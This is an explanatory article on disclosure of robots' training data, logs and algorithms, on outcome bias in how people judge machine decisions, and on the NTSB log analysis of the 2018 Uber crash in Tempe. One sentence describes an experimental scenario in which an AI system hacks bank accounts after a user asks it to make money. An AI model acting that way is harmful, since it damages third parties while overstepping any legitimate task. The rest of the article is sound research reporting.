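# Transparency of robots' training data and algorithms, and the limits of judging AI decisions by their outcomes

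## What can be disclosed about a robot's decision

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, such as an industrial arm, a driverless car or a robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers used to write the rules for such machines by hand, but many robots now get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large collection of examples. When a robot injures someone, the people assessing its decision can look at what happened, or they can ask for the training examples, the program and the records from that day. Judging the decision by what happened, without evidence of how the machine reached it, is outcome-only judgement. It leaves people open to outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out.

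Transparency has many definitions. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that treats transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and understandable to the recipient. A care-home resident and the engineer who repairs the home's robot need different information, so the draft sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses.

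### From training data to outcome

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to move crates in a warehouse and to stop whenever a person comes within reach. Its engineers film the aisles and mark every frame "stop" or "carry on". The marked footage is the training data. For other robots, the training data can include demonstrations, which are recordings of a human guiding the machine through a task. A training program then runs through the footage many times and adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, to lower a score that measures how far the network's answers are from the engineers' marks. This score is called the objective. "Algorithm" here covers the training code, the objective and the finished program, including its weights.

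In the warehouse, the trained network becomes part of the arm's policy, the software that turns sensor readings into actions. The policy receives a camera frame and issues a command to brake or keep moving, which affects what happens in the aisle. Something can be disclosed about each of these steps.

| Step | What the maker could disclose | Who would mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The footage, or a summary of who appears in it and who marked it | Certifiers and regulators; for the public, a summary |
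| Training | Code, objective, settings | Experts for a regulator or a court |
| Weights | The file, or supervised access to it | Experts for a regulator or a court |
| Policy | The exact version in use and its test results | Certifiers, accident investigators |
| Sensor input | Recorded camera frames with their times | Accident investigators, then a court |
| Action | Recorded commands and any intermediate results | Accident investigators, then a court |
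| Outcome | Incident reports and counts | Everyone |

The recorded frames and commands make up the robot's log, a time-stamped record of what it sensed, computed and did. In the IEEE draft, a basic log holds sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, a better one also includes the robot's high-level decisions, and a still better one includes the reasons for those decisions. Some roboticists want a standard recorder for this purpose, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

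No single row of the table is enough. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur find a gap in each of the upper rows. The same training data can produce many different networks, depending on the settings and starting weights, and these may differ in accuracy or in how they handle unusual cases. Someone who reviews the footage therefore cannot be certain what the arm learned from it. The objective can reveal a bad design choice. Facebook's ranking system, for example, once weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. But the objective does not fully determine behaviour either. A tester needs the trained model to establish how this particular system responds, but the model alone does not show the choices that produced it.

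### Black-box access, inside access and readable stages

Testers with black-box access can only give a system inputs and see its outputs, while those with inside access can also examine its code, weights and internal signals. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and inside access to being allowed to take it apart as well.

How much access an examiner needs is disputed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Tests can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that there are none. An examiner with access to the system's internals can search for failures by calculation instead of guessing, and can study the components one at a time. Access to training data and development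 records, which they treat as a separate category, lets the examiner trace a fault to a choice somebody made.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get. It is inexpensive, works whatever technique the maker used, protects most of the maker's secrets, and leaves no doubt that the results come from the system being tested. They also concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices and may not give a person what they need for legal recourse. These concessions bring them closer to those who argue that auditors need more than black-box access. Black-box tests are good at establishing whether a machine fails in a given situation, but an injured person usually wants to know why it did.

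Access to a robot's internals is more useful when people can read them. A modular system works in stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five for a driverless car: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. If the car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the perception stage detected the cyclist and, if it did, whether the prediction stage predicted her position incorrectly. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that maps sensor input to action, with no readable stages in between. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989, which passed a coarse camera image and laser range readings through 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction.

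The modular design is easier to investigate, but its perception stage typically passes on only a box and a label for each object and drops the rest of the scene. That stage may itself be a neural network, in which case engineers can see from its output where the decision went wrong but not why. Developers have nonetheless been moving away from many small modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying the company used to prefer the modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but found human values hard to write down as code. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems and describes a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.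 Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company's model also produces readable lists of objects and road elements, which its engineers use for validation.

The term "end-to-end" can be misleading. In an interview cited by Understanding AI, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said that it describes how a system is trained, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. An investigator who hears the term should therefore ask whether the system produces intermediate results and whether anyone saves them.

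An audit is a systematic check of a system against criteria set beforehand. Auditors can carry it out before a failure, by testing a machine that is not yet in use or trying situations that have not yet come up, or afterwards, by examining past behaviour. An auditor working before a failure can choose the situations but has to think of the right ones. After a failure, the situation is known and the difficulty is getting the records.

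### The visitor without a vest

In the invented warehouse, all the staff wear orange vests, so every person in the training footage wears one. The network learns to stop the arm for vests. The arm then passes the company's test with its own staff, stopping on all 400 approaches and never halting for an empty aisle. Some months later, a visitor in a grey coat walks up to the arm, which keeps moving and strikes her.

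| Situation | An arm that stops for people | An arm that stops for vests | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a vest | Stops | Stops | Yes |
| Empty aisle | Carries on | Carries on | Yes |
| Person without a vest | Stops | Carries on | No |
| Vest hanging on a rack | Carries on | Stops | No |

The two rules give different results only in the lower half of the table, and all the evidence came from the upper half. Even four million approaches by staff in vests would not have distinguished the rules any better than the 400 did. The accident doesn't show which rule the arm followed either, because an arm that stops for people could also have hit someone after a long clean record if its camera was blocked that morning or its brake was worn.

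The log would rule out those explanations. If the recorded frames show the visitor in plain view for two seconds, the brake passes its self-check, and no command to brake appears, the fault lies in the policy. A modular arm's log may also contain an empty list of detected people, while an end-to-end arm's log contains only frames and motor commands. In either case, the investigator still cannot tell whether the missing vest, the grey coat or the light in the aisle caused the failure.

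A replay can distinguish between these explanations. The investigator runs the same software version on the recorded frames and checks that the arm misses the visitor again. Then she edits the frames. When she paints an orange vest onto the visitor, the arm stops. When she removes the vest from a worker in an older recording, the arm keeps moving, and when she adds a vest to an empty rack, it stops. She needs the right version of the software and unaltered frames for this test. A cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of a file, can help her check both if the maker published it in advance. Waymo describes another limit of replay, which is that the surroundings in a recording do not react to what the machine does. This hardly affects an inquiry into why the arm failed to brake at a given instant. But to find out whether the visitor would have got clear if the arm had braked half a second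 earlier, the investigator needs a simulation in which the visitor can move.

The training data also show where the rule came from. Researchers call this kind of fault shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) divide what a robot observes into factors that matter to the task (*u*) and factors that do not (*v*), and show that the risk of shortcut learning arises when the two are linked in the data. They measure the link as 2*I*(*u*,*v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)), where *H* is the uncertainty about a factor and *I* is how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 when the factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. In the warehouse footage, with "person present" as *u* and "vest in view" as *v*, it is exactly 1. If people appeared in half the frames and one in ten of those frames showed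 no vest, it would still be about 0.76.

An auditor could have done that calculation before the arm moved and known from the result which test to run. The test needs only black-box access and a volunteer in ordinary clothes. The calculation alone would not have proved that the arm had learned the wrong rule, since another network trained on the same footage might have learned to recognize the human outline.

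Real robots can learn to rely on misleading cues in their training data. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy called π0 on recordings in which one camera position always went with one instruction and a second position with another. When given the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction. In *CUPID* (2025), Agia, Sinha and colleagues trained a robot arm to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background mostly accompanied the horizontal pull. When tested against a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. The researchers estimated which demonstrations had driven the failures, removed the worst half of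 the data and retrained the robot, and success rose to 84%. A rival method, which compared successful and failed attempts, appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause instead of the background, which suggests that working backwards from outcomes can mislead even when the training data is available.

Clothing can also affect whether a car brakes for a pedestrian. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, on the automatic brakes of three cars. The institute's standard test puts the dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. When researchers added reflective strips like those on road workers' outfits, a Honda and a Mazda did not slow at all, while a Subaru stopped in every trial but one, and in that one slowed by more than 80%. The Honda had earned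 the second-highest rating in the institute's earlier night-time evaluation. Varying the clothing in these black-box tests revealed the weakness, but the institute says its cause is unclear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises later tests by the motoring organisation AAA, in which the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Reasons for disclosure and reasons against it

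The warehouse accident illustrates most of the reasons for disclosure. The test results did not reveal its cause, and until someone finds it, the company may replace a working brake. Responsibility also depends on the cause. It might rest with the engineers who filmed only staff, whoever approved a test with the same gap, or a warehouse manager who ignored an instruction that visitors must wear vests. Preventing a repeat requires new footage for every arm trained on the old footage, wherever it is now. The visitor may also want to contest the maker's account, but without the records, her only evidence is that the arm hit her once, while the maker can point to 400 successful stops. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) adds informed consent and public trust to these reasons.

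Companies object that such disclosure would expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably the most valuable information about a commercial AI product, and that even black-box access could let someone reconstruct a model with enough queries. Casper and colleagues respond that other industries already manage this risk. Examiners can work through a remote interface that doesn't give them the model's weights, or on the maker's premises, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors.

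Privacy objections to disclosure are harder to answer for robots than for much other software, because robots' cameras record people where they live and work. The warehouse footage shows identifiable employees who did nothing wrong, and the log records the visitor.

Disclosure can also help people game a system. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes disclosure to regulators from disclosure to the people a system evaluates, who can then follow the rule without serving its purpose. For example, staff who know that the arm stops for vests could hang one on a rack when they want a break. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer who knows the test cases can likewise tune the system to pass them without fixing the flaw.

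The last objection is that the material is too large to read. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings, holds over a million episodes, and people learn little from looking at billions of weights. But an examiner with a specific suspicion can search the recordings. In the warehouse example, a search for every person without a vest would return very few results. Broader searches take more computing. The method that Agia and colleagues used to trace failures to demonstrations takes about as much as training the policy.

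de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, weighed much the same objections for automated decisions in general and concluded that, for the time being, full transparency was feasible for oversight bodies alone and normally inadvisable for the public. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are more suspicious of the objections themselves, and warn that talk of gaming and trade secrets can cover for decision-makers who are serving their own interests. De Laat's division also leaves the visitor in an awkward place. She is not an oversight body, and what she needs to see goes well beyond what the public would get, so her access depends on a regulator or a court obtaining the evidence while the maker still has it.

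## Experiments on how people judge machines by results

Until a regulator or a court obtains the records, anyone judging a robot's decision has little more than a short account of what it did and what happened next. Psychologists can recreate that position by writing a story about a decision, changing the ending or the decision-maker, and comparing the ratings each version receives. This shows how people judge. Testing whether their judgements track the quality of the decision requires stories in which the decision and the known odds stay the same while the result changes.

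### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, used stories about surgery to test whether people judge decisions by their results. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched cases, ratings were on average 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

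Because the students were told that the risk was 8%, the result taught them nothing more about the decision. Without that figure, they could reasonably have taken a death as evidence that the risk was high. In case students still suspected that the physician had extra information, Baron and Hershey also ran an experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the $200. Participants rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

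People showed the bias even when they believed that results should not count. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the surgery experiment about this. Seven said that the outcome was irrelevant, but all seven had rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, and all four had also favoured successes.

In another experiment, 111 students in Baron's class on decision-making said how willing they were to let a fellow student bet for them. The fellow student bet first on a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then on an ordinary one. Switching decks made sense after a loss, which suggested that the unknown deck was a poor one, but not after a win. Participants nonetheless judged the student by the results. Of those who changed their minds about the student, 13 out of 14 became more willing after two wins, and 12 out of 15 became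 less willing after two losses.

The surgery experiment was small, and students who saw both endings could remember their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a wider gap than in the original. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

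Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and they too rated successes higher than failures (1.71 versus 0.96). Neither experiment included a version that left out the outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

### The politician and the algorithm

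In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues ran dozens of experiments to test whether people judge machines differently from humans. They recruited 5,904 people in the United States through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. Between 150 and 200 people rated each version, answering questions such as how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, and whether they would have done the same.

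In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The politician or algorithm responsible for its safety can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. The researchers treat both options as having 5,000 expected survivors. Each participant read one of three endings.

| Ending | Ratings of the politician compared with the algorithm |
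|---|---|
| Tries to save everyone and fails | Higher for liking and moral correctness, lower for harm, the same for intention |
| Tries to save everyone and succeeds | Higher for liking, moral correctness and intention; more support for hiring and promotion |
| Saves half for certain | Higher for intention, but about the same for harm, moral correctness, liking, hiring and promotion |

The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the tsunami with a forest fire or a hurricane.

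After the failed evacuation, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician for the same choice, with the same odds and the same loss of life. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who fails as someone who tried to do the right thing, and an algorithm that fails as a defective system. The algorithm also scored lower than the politician when the evacuation succeeded and the whole town was saved, so it seems to have received less credit for success as well as more blame for failure. A simple rule that people judge machines by results doesn't explain the lower score after a success.

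The researchers also wrote four scenarios about road accidents, in which a supermarket's driver or driverless car hits a pedestrian or a dog. Either the victim runs in front of the vehicle, or the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree. People tended to rate the accident as slightly more harmful when the car was driverless, and the difference was largest when the swerving car injured a pedestrian. They were also more likely to say they would have done the same as the human driver than the same as the driverless car. They saw the driverless car's action as slightly more intentional, even though a falling tree or a sudden movement by the victim had caused the accident.

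### How harm and intention combine

To summarise these results, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the same equation separately to judgements of humans and of machines, using more than 27,000 individual responses:

*W* = *B*₁*H* + *B*₂*I* + *B*₃*HI* + *η* + *ε*

*W* is how wrong a participant thought the action was, from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong). *H* and *I* are the harm and intention that the participant saw in it, also from 0 to 1. The product *HI* allows harm to count for more when it looks intended. The term *η* allows for some people being harsher than others in general, and *ε* is whatever the equation fails to explain. In the simplest version, which leaves out *η*, the estimates are:

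| | Harm (*B*₁) | Intention (*B*₂) | Harm × intention (*B*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging machines | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Judging humans | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

The weight people give to harm is therefore 0.345 + 0.303*I* for a machine and 0.182 + 0.513*I* for a human. In a pure accident, where *I* is 0, harm counts nearly twice as much against the machine. As the action looks more deliberate, the gap narrows, and it closes when *I* reaches about 0.78. Above that, harm counts more against the human.

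The researchers' rule of thumb is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo goes further and calls intent irrelevant to how people judge machines. The estimates don't support a claim that strong, because the product term for machines is smaller than for humans but well above zero. People also consider results when they judge humans. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained at most 2%. The difference seems to be that people are readier to excuse humans than machines when the harm looks accidental.

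Another problem with the equation is that *H* is a participant's opinion of the harm, which can depend on who acted. The failed evacuation had the same death toll in both versions, yet people rated the algorithm's action as more harmful. Someone who already disapproves of leaving such decisions to an algorithm may see more harm in the result, so the equation can't establish that harm drives the disapproval. The researchers acknowledge this, calling their use of these ratings a "heroic assumption".

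Hidalgo and colleagues recruited only Americans, all of them online, and had them read stories instead of watching robots. They defend the written format by arguing that people will mostly encounter robots through the news and social media. Averages over so many cases also hide exceptions. For example, people judged the human more harshly than the machine when the scenario involved biased hiring or university admissions.

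Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether the gap depends on how much of a mind people see in the machine. Their 625 British participants read about "Alice", who was either a human or a machine. The researchers varied the description of the machine by changing a few words, giving it more or less agency (the ability to plan and act) and more or less experience (the ability to feel). Participants then rated Alice's actions in nine scenarios, including the failed tsunami evacuation. The simplified equations were:

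- **Low-agency machine:** *W* = 0.198 + 0.38*H* + 0.222*I*
- **High-agency machine:** *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*
- **Human:** *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*

For an accident with the greatest possible harm and no intention, Zhang and colleagues report wrongness scores of 0.58 for the low-agency machine, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.37 for the human. Describing the machine as able to plan and act removed most of the gap between machine and human, while describing it as able to feel had no consistent effect. Participants learned nothing from the description about whether the action was good. Zhang and colleagues warn that a communications team could therefore deflect criticism by rewording its description of a machine.

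### Blame when the machine gives a reason

Blame is harder to interpret than a rating of someone's thinking. Baron and Hershey accept that it can be sensible to punish people more when the consequences are worse, because the severity of the harm is a clue to how careless they were. If blame rises with harm in an experiment, that does not necessarily show outcome bias.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) varied both the result and the explanation. They told 406 people about a hospital whose AI system classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. The system gave no explanation, or gave as its reason either that she had no pre-existing conditions or that she was a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor examined her and prescribed medication, or she had a heart attack and died. Participants blamed the system, its developer and, most of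 all, the hospital more when she died. The medical explanation made no clear difference to blame compared with no explanation, but the sexist one increased it, mainly for the developer.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, an AI system rejected a job applicant. As in the later experiment, an explanation made a difference when it revealed a fault. An ordinary explanation changed nothing, while a sexist one increased blame for the developer and the company using the system, but not for the system itself.

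This is only limited evidence about transparency, because a sentence about pre-existing conditions gives a reader very little to assess and none of these experiments supplied a log or a replay. Lima and colleagues also didn't tell participants how often the hospital's system made mistakes, so participants could reasonably take the woman's death as a sign that it worked badly. Some evidence suggests that information about a decision-maker's reasons can help. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which outcome bias weakened when people had to consider the decision-maker's intentions before rating the decision.

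*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that had to break one social norm to follow another. Justifications, which told people what values the action had served, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did. They worked even on people who disagreed with what the robot had done. This helps a maker whose robot acted well, but a persuasive justification could also restore trust in a robot that acted badly. Checking whether the justification matches what the robot computed requires the robot's log.

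Harm usually increases blame, but *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found weak evidence of the opposite for robots. The study varied whether a human, a company or a robot had certain knowledge and whether harm followed. Participants blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not, but the difference only just reached statistical significance when the robot had the knowledge (*p* = 0.047) and fell short when it did not (*p* = 0.078).

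Research on driverless cars is also divided. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that outside events caused the accidents in their scenarios, which may be why their results differ from studies of driver error.

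*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people hold manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car drives itself than when a human does. People also assign some responsibility to passengers who had no control, partly because they expect passengers to have foreseen the danger.

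With other AI systems, people can put much of the blame on the machine itself. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. They judged the system more severely than the user on every measure, including how well each could have foreseen the losses.

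Blaming the machine can hurt the victim financially. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault. The jurors moved its share to the victim or the system's user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation. In much of the United States, a victim's share of fault reduces her compensation, and under the strictest rule any fault eliminates it. If real jurors did the same with robots, the visitor in the warehouse could receive less compensation because the arm that hit her cannot be sued.

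### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

Participants in the tsunami experiment knew the odds, so a failed evacuation gave them no reason to think worse of the decision. People judging a real machine rarely know what it estimated or how reliable the estimate was. Baron and Hershey regard the result as legitimate evidence about the decision in that situation.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the evacuation had a 50% chance of success or only a 10% chance. A failure has a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. One failure therefore raises the probability of the second case from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Five failures in five independent emergencies of the same kind raise it to about 95%. A single result is weak evidence, but a long series can be strong evidence, as with crash statistics for a fleet.

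A fault in one robot is likely to be present in others that run the same software, whereas one politician's bad judgement does not carry over to other politicians. This gives people a reason to take a machine's failures seriously. But it can't justify harsher ratings when a tree falls in front of the car, or when the odds were known and the evacuation was unlucky. Participants may have doubted the odds they were given, particularly when an algorithm was in charge. Baron and Hershey consider that possibility in their own experiments and conclude that the judgement would still be biased unless people had good reason to doubt the odds.

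A log can supply the information that observers of a real failure lack. If it shows that the algorithm estimated a 50% chance from sound data, the deaths are no further evidence against its choice. An estimate of 90% based on a broken tide gauge would mean that the decision process was faulty even if everyone survived. But people may never ask for the log when everyone survives since, as Baron and Hershey observe, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

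## The Uber crash in Tempe: the video and the logs

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looked into the crash and contradicted what the local police chief had concluded from a video. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash.

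### The police chief's verdict

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, watched footage from the car's outward-facing cameras and gave a newspaper her opinion the next day. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) quotes her as saying it "would have been difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a human or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. Moir then told a second newspaper that the crash was "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. She was judging by the outcome alone, since the footage didn't show how the software had reached its decisions.

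Others who watched the video came to the opposite view. In a reaction carried by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said he thought the video strongly suggested a failure by Uber's system. The car had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, and he expected both to detect someone moving on an open road. In IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018), the transport researcher Noah Goodall estimated that Herzberg had crossed about 42 feet of road before the car hit her, which takes more than ten seconds at walking pace. Goodall could not tell from the video whether the lidar system had missed her, mistaken her for something harmless or mispredicted where she was going.

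The video also made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 125 feet away. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle along Herzberg's likely route while a colleague drove the same car towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet. He was going at only 5 mph and knew whom to look for, but that can hardly explain a fivefold difference. Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) describes a later study in which lighting consultants put the visibility distance at 1,700 feet, even without headlights, and found no explanation for the underexposed footage.

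Three months after the crash, Moir's own department called it "entirely avoidable". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), officers calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet before impact and stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. They based their case against Vasquez on video from inside the car and on records showing that her phone had been streaming a television programme. Sieg (2018), a reporter for KJZZ in Arizona, noted that the police did not blame Uber. Their evidence about Vasquez did not explain why a car with radar and lidar had not braked.

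### The last six seconds in the log

Uber's system was modular. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, describes its stages. The software detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then usually assigned the object a goal, such as travelling along its lane. The software used this goal and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to predict where the object would go, and planned the car's path accordingly.

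The car's log contained the results of these stages for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
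| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins and software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

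The log rules out the first of the three failures that Goodall had considered. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was 350 feet away, and the system tracked her from then on. But it never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded her tracking history. With only one known position, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, it predicted that she would continue along the left lane, as it assumed a vehicle or bicycle there would, rather than keep walking across the road.

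This affected the plan the software made 1.5 seconds before impact. It treated Herzberg as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward. By the time it relabelled her as a bicycle in the car's path, 0.3 seconds later, there was no longer room to steer around her.

Labeling Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, and she was about 380 feet from the nearest one. It could still have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had consistently identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect people to cross in such places, because it trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet the company had not fixed how the software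 handled pedestrians away from crosswalks.

Two more rules determined what happened in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

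After the delay, the software braked up to the limit if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not allowed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. On Mill Avenue, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and Vasquez did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it.

The car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph before it hit Herzberg. The log shows that the software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before the impact because the car was going to turn right at the next junction. Without the log, outsiders could easily have mistaken the slowdown for an attempt to avoid her.

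### How late the car could have braked

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 44.8 mph (20.0 metres per second) and Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², that is 20.0² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres (94 feet). The table compares the distance needed with the distance available at several moments. The first two available distances come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated by adding up the logged speeds over time.

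| Seconds before impact | Distance to the impact point | Distance needed to stop at 7 m/s² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | 28 m | Stops with 79 m to spare |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 29 m | Stops with 45 m to spare |
| 2.5 | 48 m | 28 m | Stops with 20 m to spare |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 27 m | Barely stops |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 27 m | Hits her |

If the car could have braked fully at once, braking could therefore have begun as late as about 1.5 seconds before the impact, roughly four seconds after the radar first detected Herzberg. But braking could build up at only 5 m/s³, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and would have had to start about 2.2 seconds before the impact. Either way, the software had more than three seconds after first detecting her in which it could have started braking and still stopped the car within Uber's own limits, if it had predicted her path correctly.

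When the software finally recognised the emergency, the car would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in the remaining 22 metres. This was above Uber's limit but slightly below the 9.0 m/s² that police found the car could reach on that road. The car covered about 19 of those 22 metres during the one-second delay.

The rule against braking hard just to soften a crash may have had a limited effect, because another rule limited how quickly braking could build up. If the car had braked at a full 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. With the build-up limit in force, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later changed both rules, allowing hard braking to reduce the force of a crash and raising the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

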